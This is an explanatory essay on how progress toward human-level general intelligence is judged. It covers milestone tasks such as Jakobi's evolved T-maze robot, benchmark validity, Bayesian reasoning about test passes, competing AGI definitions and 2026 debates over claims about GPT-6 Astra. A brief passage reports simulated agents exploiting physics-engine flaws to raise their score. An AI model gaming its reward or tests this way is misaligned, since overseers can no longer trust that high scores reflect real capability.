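# What counts as progress toward human-level general intelligence in evolved and learned agents

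## What is a milestone task, and what could it tell us?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the goal of building a machine that matches the breadth and skill of human cognition. Researchers have pursued it for decades but still disagree about exactly how to define it and how to tell whether they are getting closer. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, written for Google DeepMind, Burnell and Kelly (2026) attribute the difficulty of measuring progress to a shortage of empirical tools for testing general intelligence.

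Many researchers fall back on milestone tasks, which are simple tasks they treat as steps toward general intelligence, such as finding the way through a maze or recalling a cue after a delay. These tasks are easy to run and score, but it is harder to tell whether passing one is evidence about anything beyond the task itself.

Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, used a task of this kind. A Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot, drives down a corridor, and partway along a lamp shines on it from the left or the right. At the T-junction at the end, the robot must turn toward the side the lamp was on, although the lamp is by then behind it. Jakobi produced the robot's controller by simulated evolution, loaded it onto a real Khepera and ran 60 trials in corridors of three widths. The robot turned correctly every time. Guessing would have been correct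 about half the time, so luck is not a plausible explanation for the result.

The robot can do the task with a network of ten artificial neurons, which is more than it needs. In *Evolving Internal Memory for T-Maze Tasks in Noisy Environments*, Kim evolved simpler controllers for a simulated version and found that two internal states were enough. The controller starts in a "turn right" state and switches to a "turn left" state when it sees a light on the left. It is hard to see general intelligence in that, but this is an intuition, and it is unreliable on harder tasks, where a pass looks impressive and nobody knows how simple the mechanism behind it might be.

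### Evolution, training and their scores

An agent is a system that receives observations from an environment and chooses actions in it. The Khepera's environment was the corridor, and its observations were readings from its light sensors and its infrared sensors, which reach about 8 cm. Its actions were the speeds of its two wheels, which the controller set ten times a second. A reward is a number that an agent receives for its actions as it goes along. Fitness is a number that the experimenter's program assigns to a whole agent after testing it and uses to select which agents reproduce.

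Jakobi's population held 100 controllers, each encoded as a string of 140 bits that fixed the network's connections and thresholds. One round of evolution went like this:

1. The program picked a group of nine neighbouring controllers and drew two parents from it, with better odds for the fitter ones.
2. It copied the parents' bits into a child, usually splicing the two strings together, and flipped about two bits at random.
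3. It tested the child, and tested both parents again because the scores were noisy.
4. The child took the place of one of the less fit controllers in the group.

Each generation consisted of 100 such births, and good controllers appeared within about 1,000 generations. This took four hours on a 1990s workstation and would have taken more than 17 months on a real robot.

Training works on one agent at a time. The agent has adjustable parameters θ, which in a neural network are the connection weights. In reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from rewards, the quantity to maximise is the expected return. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, write it in essentially this form:

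J(θ) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive moments, E is the average over many runs, and γ is a discount, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. In one common kind of update, the agent acts for a while with its current weights, and the program records the agent's observations, actions and rewards. The program uses that record to estimate whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower J. It then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that raises J. Language models get most of their early training from text instead of rewards, but the update is similar. The model predicts the next word, and the program measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it.

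Evolution compares finished agents and needs only a ranking of them. Jakobi's program, for example, selected by rank. Training uses its score to determine whether to increase or decrease each weight. Both stall if every small change leaves the score unchanged.

Measuring how far the work has come is different from guiding selection, and Jakobi's experiment used a separate measure for each. In simulation, a controller earned points for the distance it travelled, plus a bonus of 100 for turning the right way, averaged over ten runs. The distance points gave selection something to work on early, when no controller could yet reach the junction, because one that crawled halfway down the corridor would beat one that spun on the spot. These points don't help an observer judge progress, since a robot can collect plenty of them in the wrong arm. Jakobi judged success only by whether the real robot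 did the task reliably.

Another reason to keep the scores apart is that the process will exploit whatever score it optimises. Muratore and colleagues mention simulated agents that learned to exploit flaws in the physics engine. (A fitness score can even steer evolution away from the solution, a problem known as deception.) A high score is therefore weaker evidence when the same measure shaped the agent.

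It is obvious how an observer should score a turn at a junction, but not how to score larger aims. In *Born to Learn*, Soltoggio, Stanley and Risi (2017) reviewed work on evolved networks that keep learning during their lifetimes, so that learning is one search running inside another, evolution. They found that experimenters use a wide range of performance measures because they state their aims loosely, as an increase in "intelligence" or "adaptability".

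### Three kinds of value

Arguments about milestone tasks often go wrong because people use "progress" to mean three different things. A task has *diagnostic* value if passing it shows something about what the agent can do now. It has *predictive* value if passing it helps predict the agent's other abilities. It has *constructive* value if people can build on the agent or the method that produced it.

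A task's diagnostic value depends on what psychologists call construct validity. A construct is a trait that nobody can observe directly, such as memory or reasoning. According to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), Cronbach and Meehl formalised the idea of checking whether a test measures the construct its designers had in mind. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to AI in *Measuring what Matters*. They say that a benchmark, meaning a set of test items with a scoring rule, has construct validity to the degree that its scores support claims about the ability in question. The corridor task, for example, measures memory only if the experimenter prevents the robot from solving it without memory. Kim points out that a robot that is free to steer can drift to the lit side when it sees the lamp and follow that wall around the corner. Kim prevented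 this by forcing the robot straight ahead.

The same worry applies to tests of far more capable systems. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review articles on 445 language-model benchmarks. About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions (47.8%) were contested, and only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the test measured the right thing. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. Two reasoning tests should rank models more alike than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do, but often they did not. When scored for accuracy, BBQ, a widely reported test of social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like other tests of bias. This counts against using BBQ accuracy as a measure of bias. The overlap among capability tests is more ambiguous,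 because abilities that really rise together in these models would produce the same pattern.

A valid test may still not predict success at other tasks. Kim's two-state controller passes the one-lamp corridor, but success there does not carry over to a version with two lamps in which only the first counts. Solving every case of that version takes three states. Human test scores can predict more. In the discussion below Goertzel and Wigmore's *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?* (2011), Goertzel observed that skill at verbal analogies goes along with many useful abilities in humans, whereas the narrow programs that solved analogy problems at the time had no other useful abilities.

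A milestone task has constructive value if it helps researchers build general AI, which may have little to do with how intelligent the agent that solves it is. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Bryson notes that narrow goals such as game playing later helped to advance machine intelligence. Clune (2019) argues in *AI-GAs* that building blocks bring general AI closer only if someone eventually combines them. He expects this to be extremely hard, since a part can work well with some parts and badly with others. The successful efforts he cites combined roughly six to thirteen parts, while the finished machine might require dozens or hundreds.

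The three values differed for the corridor robot. Its success showed at most that it could hold one fact for a few seconds, and it predicted almost nothing else, but the method behind it remained useful long afterward. Jakobi's simulation was crude, about 300 lines of code, and he compensated by randomly varying the corridor's width, the robot's starting angle and the length of the lit stretch from trial to trial. Where the simulation was plainly wrong, as with the walls around the junction, he scrambled the sensor readings so that no controller could rely on them. The surviving controllers worked in reality, including in an 11 cm corridor narrower than any they had met in simulation.

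Roboticists now call this domain randomization, and *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017) dates its use in robotics back at least to Jakobi's paper. Later successes covered in the survey *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) include a quadrotor that flew on a controller trained in randomized simulations and a robot hand that handled a physical Rubik's Cube. According to *FADA* (2026), the technique is now standard for humanoid robots. It is less clear how much of this work descends from the corridor task. Muratore and colleagues corrected a common belief that domain randomization arrived with deep learning, which suggests that some later users came to it without knowing the earlier work. The technique has benefited robot control, but nobody has shown that it has brought progress toward general intelligence.

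Conversely, an agent can score well now but have poor prospects later. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) studied coding agents that rewrite their own code, with each rewrite producing a child agent. Earlier systems chose which agent to extend mainly by its benchmark score. Wang and colleagues found that the measures those systems used correlated only 0.27 to 0.44 with how productive an agent's descendants turned out to be, so the best current coder was often not the best one to extend. Their own measure, which pools the results of an agent's descendants, reached 0.63 to 0.78.

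### How far a pass should move a belief

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that some system is close to general intelligence, and then the system passes a task. How much should the 10% change? Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the answer in terms of odds:

odds after the pass = odds before × (share of near systems that pass ÷ share of far systems that pass)

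The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If it is 1, passing the task provides no evidence, no matter how hard the task looked. The table gives three example tasks with invented numbers, each starting from a probability of 10%.

| Task (invented figures) | Near systems that pass | Far systems that pass | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 90% | 10.5% | 5.3% |
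| B | 60% | 5% | 57% | 4.5% |
| C | 99.9% | 90% | 11% | 0.1% |

A belief of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. A pass multiplies those odds by the pass rate among near systems divided by the pass rate among other systems. For task A, this ratio is 95/90, or about 1.06, so a pass barely changes the belief. For task B, it is 60/5, or 12, so a pass raises the odds to 12 to 9, which is a belief of 57%. Task B is a much better test, even though four in ten near systems fail it, because almost no other systems pass it.

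Failure has its own ratio, calculated from the shares of systems that fail. On task C, 0.1% of near systems and 10% of other systems fail, so a failure divides the odds that a system is near by 100, while a pass hardly changes them. Easy tasks are mainly useful because failing one can be far more informative than passing it. This only works if near systems almost never fail, and they may fail for trivial reasons. Bean and colleagues found that about a fifth of benchmarks require answers in a specific format that can itself be difficult for a model, so a failure may not show that the system lacks the ability being tested.

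The ratio also depends on which far systems are in the comparison, so the same task can be better evidence about one agent than about another. If the far systems are controllers evolved for the corridor over 1,000 generations, nearly all of them pass, the ratio is close to 1, and a success is poor evidence. If nobody prepared them for the corridor, fewer pass, and a success can be decent evidence.

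Goertzel and Wigmore give a reason to expect low ratios for intermediate tests in general. In their hypothetical, human-level intelligence takes ten components working together, and a system with only six or seven can hardly do anything. For any given task, some simple special-purpose program does better than the incomplete general system. The programs that pass intermediate tests would then mostly be special-purpose ones, and the ratio could even drop below 1, so that a pass would count slightly against a system being on the way to AGI. One of their examples is the coffee test, in which a machine must enter an unfamiliar house and work out how to make coffee. Some researchers think only a system well on the way to AGI could pass, while others expect that narrow methods could be made to.

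They present this as a qualitative argument and say they have proved nothing. The hypothesis is also convenient for anyone whose project has no results, since it excuses the lack of them. But anyone who holds that intermediate results cannot count against a project must also give up citing them as evidence of progress.

Using the ratio assumes that we can already sort systems into those near general intelligence and those far from it. A researcher who defines general intelligence by the range of jobs a system can do will draw that line in a different place from one who defines it by how fast a system learns something new, so they will give different weight to the same pass.

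## What would count as human-level general intelligence?

Six definitions recur in arguments about AGI. They differ in what a system must do, how well it must do it and which humans it must match.

### Passing for human

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed an imitation game. Judges exchange typed messages with a machine and a person, and the machine passes if the judges cannot reliably tell which is which. By this standard, a system makes progress when judges mistake it for a person more often.

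Language models now pass common versions of the Turing test. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had people hold two five-minute conversations at the same time, one with a person and one with a program, and then pick the person. When GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a humanlike persona, judges picked it 73% of the time, significantly more often than they picked the person. They picked LLaMa-3.1, given the same instructions, 56% of the time, not significantly more or less often than the person. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a model passed in Finnish, although the researchers had expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. The judges' final answers were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times.

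A stricter version gave the opposite result. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, followed Turing's original instructions as closely as they could, and only one participant mistook the model for a person. They conclude that claims of a pass are premature. But their model was GPT-4, which is older than GPT-4.5, so the stricter rules may not explain the different result.

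A bigger problem is that the test measures resemblance to a person, so its scores are a poor guide to what a program can do. Jones and Bergen also tested ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns the user's own phrases into questions, and GPT-4o, which could write code and translate between languages. Judges took ELIZA for the person 23% of the time and GPT-4o 21%.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, point out that a machine has to hide its speed at arithmetic and fake typing errors to do well in the Turing test. They also recall a judge who took a real person for a machine because "no human being would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare". An intelligent machine could therefore fail the test, and an unintelligent one could pass, at least in principle, by looking up its replies in an enormous table of stored answers. The robot that turns toward the lamp in Jakobi's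 corridor would score nothing on the test, since it cannot hold a conversation.

### Doing people's jobs

The computer scientist Nils Nilsson suggested in 2005 that employment would make a better test than conversation. Under his employment test, machines reach human level when they can do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay, and the share of those jobs that they do acceptably measures the field's progress. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) includes this test in its collection of proposals.

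OpenAI's definition, which appears in Kagi News' *OpenAI AGI claim intensifies AI safety debate* (2026), is "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This standard is stricter than Nilsson's for each job, because the system must act on its own and do better than humans rather than just acceptable work, but it is less demanding overall because it covers only "most" work.

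Progress here means taking over work that machines could not do before. This measure is useful because employers can check it and most people care about the result. Nobody pays for solving a toy maze, so that counts only if the skill transfers to paid work, such as warehouse deliveries.

However, machines can come to do a larger share of jobs without any gain in generality. A hundred programs that each do one job raise Nilsson's figure as much as one program that does all hundred. Using the figure to measure general intelligence requires adding the condition that one system does all the jobs, which OpenAI's plural "systems" leaves open. The target also changes with the economy, because work that machines make very cheap stops being valuable and may no longer be counted.

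A job can also be harder than the tasks that make it up. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an essay in a Chinese technology outlet, describes a San Francisco shop that an AI system ran by itself. The system fell behind on the rent, approved leave requests without checking them and lost $62,000 in four months.

### Reward across every computable environment

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that did not depend on human jobs or human judges. They condensed some 70 informal definitions into one idea, an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then wrote it as a formula:

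Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule that turns everything the agent has seen so far into its next action.
- μ is an environment, whose rewards fix the agent's goal.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
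- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, known as its Kolmogorov complexity.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Every extra bit of program halves it.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to the simpler ones because they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. Under this weighting, an agent that expects the simple pattern does better on average.

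Suppose only two environments exist. In the first, which takes 3 bits to describe, the agent has two actions and earns reward whenever it switches between them. The second is chess, which takes 10 bits. (These lengths are invented, and real programs would be far longer.) The switching game has a weight of 1/8, or 0.125, and chess 1/1,024, or about 0.001.

| Agent | Reward in switching game | Reward in chess | Υ |
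|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect chess machine | 0 | 1 | 0.0010 |
| Simple learner | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1125 |
| Simple learner that also masters chess | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1135 |
| Simple learner, slightly better at switching | 1 | 0 | 0.1250 |

The simple learner scores about 115 times as high as the chess machine. Closing the learner's last small gap in the switching game would add 0.0125 to its score, roughly 13 times as much as going from no chess ability to perfect play would add. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, below a basic learner that keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation.

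Some readers will see the very high weight on the simplest problems as a reason to reject the definition, and *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) criticizes this weighting. Still, of the six definitions, this one is the most favorable to milestone tasks, because simple tasks carry most of the score. A high score requires the same agent to handle many of them. A controller evolved for one corridor collects little reward elsewhere, while an agent that can learn its way around any small maze collects reward in many environments. But a task that is simple for a person may take a long program to describe, as a physical corridor with noisy sensors would.

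Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because finding K(μ) requires showing that no shorter program describes the environment. Some shorter candidates keep running, and Turing proved that no general procedure can tell which programs will eventually stop. A candidate that is still running might yet produce the right description, so the search can give an upper limit for K but often cannot confirm the exact value. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating the score by generating random environment programs, testing the agent in each and weighting the results by program length. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the original measure as a theoretical definition that is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

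K also depends on the programming language. In a language with chess built in, chess might take 3 bits and the switching game 10, and the chess machine would score higher. Legg and Hutter expect the choice between simple languages to matter little for very capable agents, but concede that it can change how agents rank and that nobody has found an elegant solution.

The most awkward feature of Υ for judging human-level intelligence is that nobody knows where a person would fall on the scale. The top belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run. Legg and Hutter note that much of the brain is specialised for handling human senses, and they wonder whether a person would score much higher than some learning algorithms. They consider the lack of a human yardstick a merit, since they wanted to measure any agent. But it means that even a reliable rise in Υ would not show how far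 an agent still has to go to match people.

### Learning new skills efficiently

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that no amount of skill at a known task shows intelligence, because a developer can produce the skill by, for example, building in prior knowledge. The engineers of a chess program do the thinking and write the result into the program, which Chollet holds is then no more intelligent than a sheet of paper with a proof written on it.

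The other way to gain skill is to use more data. Chollet imagines a program that stores a huge number of game situations, each paired with a good action. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar stored one and takes the action paired with it. With enough stored situations, it can play any video game for which its developers can generate unlimited data. More data improves its play but not its ability to handle situations unlike the stored ones.

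He applies this to OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and ordinary players found ways to beat it reliably within days of its public release.

Chess skill seems so impressive in a person because it is good evidence of a broader ability. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it within one lifetime, using an ability that would also have worked for many other things. We can't infer the same ability from a machine's chess skill if the machine acquired that skill in another way.

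Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how much the new situations differ from the old. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice on tasks that neither has seen, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill. Under this definition, a system makes progress if it needs less practice or can handle less familiar tasks after the same practice, but not if it scores higher because it had more training data.

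He also distinguishes the process that learns from the program it produces. When an algorithm trains a network to play a game, the algorithm is the candidate for intelligence, and the finished network is only a fixed skill. By the same reasoning, the candidate in Jakobi's experiment is the evolutionary search that produced the corridor controller. An evolved network that keeps learning while it acts can itself be a candidate, because it acquires new skills.

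Chollet rejects Legg and Hutter's universal scale. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that all problem-solving methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem with equal weight. The theorem supports his view that a measure of intelligence needs a chosen range of tasks, but it does not refute Legg and Hutter, because their measure weights problems very unequally.

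He chooses human tasks and stresses how specialised people are. They are good at finding a short route through a set of points but very bad at finding the longest one. They navigate well in two dimensions but hardly at all in four. Evolution thus prepared people for tasks much like a maze, and a fair comparison between a person and a machine in a maze would have to account for that head start.

The main objection to Chollet's view is that speed of learning and level of ability are separate. A commenter on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues, who observe that a chess master who needed ten years to learn is as good a player as one who needed a single year. That is true of their chess, but the faster learner would probably do better at an unfamiliar game, and Chollet cares about unfamiliar problems.

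*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs Chollet's tests, turns his idea into a goal for AGI, which is to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels in the foundation's unfamiliar games.

### Matching a named group of people

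In 2023 Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed to grade systems on two separate scales. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) set out the standards:

- Emerging: equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better
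- Competent: at the 50th percentile of skilled adults
- Expert: at the 90th percentile
- Virtuoso: at the 99th percentile
- Superhuman: better than every human

AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is a virtuoso in one narrow field. The general AI systems of about 2024 only reached the "emerging" level.

On these scales, a system advances when it outperforms more people on a wide range of tasks. Getting even better at Go doesn't make it more general. The scales are weakest in how they treat range, because Morris and colleagues class systems as either narrow or general, so a system that expands from one field to six may show no progress. *Defining AI Agents* summarises a critique of this by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who propose five degrees of generality instead.

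Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide cognition into ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception, based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed from correlations between people's test scores. They then adapt tests made for people to AI systems. Gaining a missing ability, such as forming lasting memories, raises a system's score a lot, but knowing more than a well-educated adult doesn't raise it at all. GPT-5 scored 57%, and long-term memory storage was among its weakest areas.

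Burnell, Kelly and colleagues use a different list of ten faculties, which includes attention, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking). They compare systems with a representative sample of adults who have completed at least upper secondary education. One of their benchmarks for a strong system is a score above the sample's median in all ten.

Most people would probably fail a test of "human-level" intelligence that required them to score above the median in all ten faculties. Half of the sample falls below the median in any one faculty. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would be above the median in all of them (½ multiplied by itself ten times is 1/1,024). Human abilities are correlated to some extent, so the true share is higher, but it would reach half only if the same people were above the median in every faculty.

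Chollet's argument applies to all three proposals. A person who does well on a reasoning test has probably not seen thousands of near copies of its questions, but a language model may have. Burnell and colleagues therefore ask for private test questions, which stop a model from memorising answers, although developers can still train it heavily on the same type of question.

### Has it already arrived?

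Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in Nature in February 2026 that current language models already have general intelligence. Their comment, "Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear", starts from the informal idea of a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can.

In Johnson's summary for their university, UC San Diego, general intelligence requires breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth in each. It does not require perfection, mastery of everything, a humanlike mind or superhuman ability, since no individual person has all of these. The four then set out three tiers of evidence: ordinary conversation, expert work such as gold-medal olympiad performance, and revolutionary discovery. Models had reached the first two, and people count as generally intelligent without reaching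 the third.

Several critics replied that behaviour is the wrong kind of evidence. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argue that very different processes can produce the same output. In the 1960s, experimenters trained pigeons to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without. The birds could also sort photographs they hadn't seen before, but nobody concluded that they could reason flexibly. In a more recent comparison, language models often agreed with people about which news sources were reliable, but when there was little evidence, the people tended to hold back while the models gave confident answers. Since this difference showed up in the models' behaviour, it is a reason to test behaviour more closely rather than to disregard it.

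*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) gives another example. Centaur is a language model further trained on more than ten million choices people made in 160 psychology experiments. It predicts human choices well, which its makers took as a sign that it might work like a human mind. Da Pelo and colleagues got a comparable fit to human choices from ordinary language models, without the extra training, by giving them a description of how one of the experiments paid out. They measured the fit differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a model can match human choices without sharing the human process.

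The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting at Daily Nous, says the giant table of stored answers could match a person's typed replies even though only its programmers would be intelligent. He thinks it reasonable to infer intelligence from a person's behaviour but refuse to infer it from a computer's, because we know that the person is using a human brain.

Likelihood ratios explain part of this. Very few people who converse and solve problems well lack general intelligence, so such behaviour is strong evidence of it in a person. Engineers build machines specifically to produce this behaviour, so it may be weaker evidence in a machine, but it doesn't follow that it is no evidence. Maudlin also says that language models prove an unintelligent system can produce good answers without being larger than the visible universe, but this assumes the point in dispute, that language models are unintelligent.

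Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, replied in Nature that the human mind is a black box but language models are not. Vannacci argues that people designed these models and that a known mechanism, predicting the next piece of text, is enough to explain what they do, so there is no need to invoke intelligence. This argument seems to prove too much, because it implies that people would stop being intelligent if neuroscientists one day fully explained human behaviour in terms of brain cells. Knowing how developers trained a network is also far from knowing how it works inside, and Bergen says the field does not understand why its own systems succeeded.

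Critics also object to the definition. Daniel Story, also at Daily Nous, points out that the four start from the tasks a human can do, but later dismiss tasks that need a body on the grounds that requiring them shows human-centred bias. Quattrociocchi and colleagues complain that the term has lost its original meaning, which they say included performing reliably in new situations and pursuing goals independently.

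Some of their evidence soon became outdated. They wrote that models struggle with long chains of work and that their mathematical results mostly recombine known techniques. By September, according to Huxiu, GPT-6 Astra was working alone on complex tasks for days. AGI Society reports that OpenAI also disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, an unreleased model generated the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. AGI Society cautions against treating what several systems can do together as what any one of them can do.

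OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." Bauschard (2026) points out in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that this was not a formal declaration that OpenAI had built AGI. When a reporter asked whether he was making such a declaration, Brockman answered that the term was no longer tied to OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a spiritual concept. Jensen Huang, the head of chip maker NVIDIA, said outright that AGI had arrived. AGI Society notes that neither man gave a definition or a test.

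For *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser interviewed researchers about Astra, and each applied a different standard. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, which were inarticulate but could attempt almost anything. Joscha Bach objects that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet, which is close to Chollet's view. Ben Goertzel finds that Astra does only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark.

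Huxiu's essay treats such disagreement as proof that AGI has not arrived, arguing that its arrival would end the debate. But these researchers disagree about what counts as AGI as well as what the machine can do, and a more capable machine would not settle the first question.

### Is it the wrong goal?

Some researchers would rather drop the term "human-level". *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that it has no fixed reference point, because people differ so much in ability, education, culture and access to tools. It adds that even an agreed human baseline would not help, since people are adapted to a narrow range of tasks and are not general in any formal sense. On this view, calling a system human-level is a sociological comparison and cannot be the basis for a theory.

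In *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026) argue that human intelligence is largely social, embodied and collective, so measuring a machine against one person leaves out much of what the machine is supposed to match.

*The Relativity of AGI* is right that nature supplies no standard human. But people also differ in height, and we can still say that a door is too low for 95% of adults. The sample that Burnell and colleagues propose makes claims about human level checkable in the same way, though another researcher could reasonably choose to include different people. Chen and his colleagues also accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but reply that clear cases remain: people have general intelligence and pocket calculators do not. Clear cases are enough to give the term a meaning, but they are little help in classifying a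 system that falls in between.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that humans are specialised, so copying them is not a route to generality, and that AI does not have to be general to be powerful. The paper proposes "superhuman adaptable intelligence" as a better goal than human-level general intelligence. On that view, a system that became much better than people at designing medicines, and at nothing else, could count as progress.

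*Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects conflicting definitions of AGI and argues that researchers would choose better goals if they stopped organising their work around the term. *Turing cycles* (2026) disputes some details of the Nature comment it responds to, but considers the question itself the larger problem. Clune, who wants to evolve general AI, declines to define it.

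*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) makes the strongest claim, that AGI is impossible. It argues that building AGI would require modelling systems that mathematics cannot adequately model. The weak step is the assumption that builders need such a model. Evolution and training both produce working agents that their makers could not have written down. Jakobi's ten-neuron controller is a very small example. It is an open question whether these methods can produce human-level abilities, but an argument that AGI is impossible would have to rule that out.

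A more modest position is that the term is usable as long as people say what they mean by it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) holds that nobody can publicly settle a claim about AGI until the claimant specifies the definition, the comparison group, the range of tasks and the rule for deciding.

### One upgrade under six definitions

Suppose a company sells an office assistant built on a language model. Over a year, its developers train it on a million worked examples from accounting, law and insurance. They also teach it to give quick, short answers, and the training makes it more likely to stick with the first pattern it finds. The table compares the old and new versions, using invented figures.

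| Definition | What changed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation (Turing) | Judges take it for a person 15% of the time, down from 50% | Backward |
| Jobs (Nilsson, OpenAI) | It does 45% of jobs acceptably, up from 30%, and outperforms people at 35% of valuable work, up from 20% | Forward |
| Reward in all environments (Legg and Hutter) | Its average reward in a sample of simple, unfamiliar games falls from 0.9 to 0.8 | Probably backward |
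| Efficiency of learning (Chollet) | It still needs 20 hours to learn a game that people learn in one | No change |
| Levels (Morris and colleagues) | It matches the median skilled adult on 55% of tasks, up from 45% | Up from "emerging" to "competent" |
| Well-educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | It already had full marks for knowledge, and still stores no lasting memories | No change |

All six verdicts are about the same upgrade, and none is based on a mistake. A company that wants its paperwork done should care about the jobs, while a researcher who wants to know whether the assistant could handle an unfamiliar problem should care more about how it learns, which the year's work did not improve.

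Now suppose the new version also finds its way out of a maze. Turing's judges and the assistant's customers would not notice. Morris and colleagues could add one task to a long list, and Legg and Hutter could add the reward from one more environment. Chollet would first ask how many similar mazes the developers had trained it on. He would count the escape as evidence of an ability to learn only if they had used very few or none, and then only for problems of that kind.

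## How is progress scored in today's learned systems?

To measure a system's progress, researchers have to choose tests, give them to the system and turn the results into a scale. In late 2026 they were using or debating four main scales. Two draw on the psychology of human ability, one rates tasks by how long they take people, and one measures how well a model predicts text.

A scale measures progress poorly unless equal steps represent roughly equal progress from bottom to top. Scales built from psychological tests may also be misleading, because a test that measures memory in a person may measure something else in a machine.

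### A battery of human tests

Psychologists built Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory by giving many different tests to large numbers of people and using factor analysis to find which scores rise and fall together. For example, people who do well on one vocabulary test usually do well on another, but may be only average at rotating shapes in their heads. Psychologists group tests whose scores move together, assuming that these tests draw on the same ability.

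The resulting map of abilities has three layers, which *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) takes from the psychologist Kevin McGrew. The bottom layer contains more than 80 narrow abilities, such as scanning a picture for a path. The middle layer contains 16 broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning and short-term memory. The top layer is a single general factor, g, because people who are good at one broad ability tend to be better than average at the others.

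In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, including McGrew, based a score for machines on the map. The score covers ten domains, each worth 10%, and 100% is the level of a highly proficient, well-educated adult. They left out touch and movement because they wanted to measure the mind and not its sensors and muscles.

| Domain (10 points each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
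|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the missing letter in "do_r" | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra, geometry and calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden card-sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
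| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address the user mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
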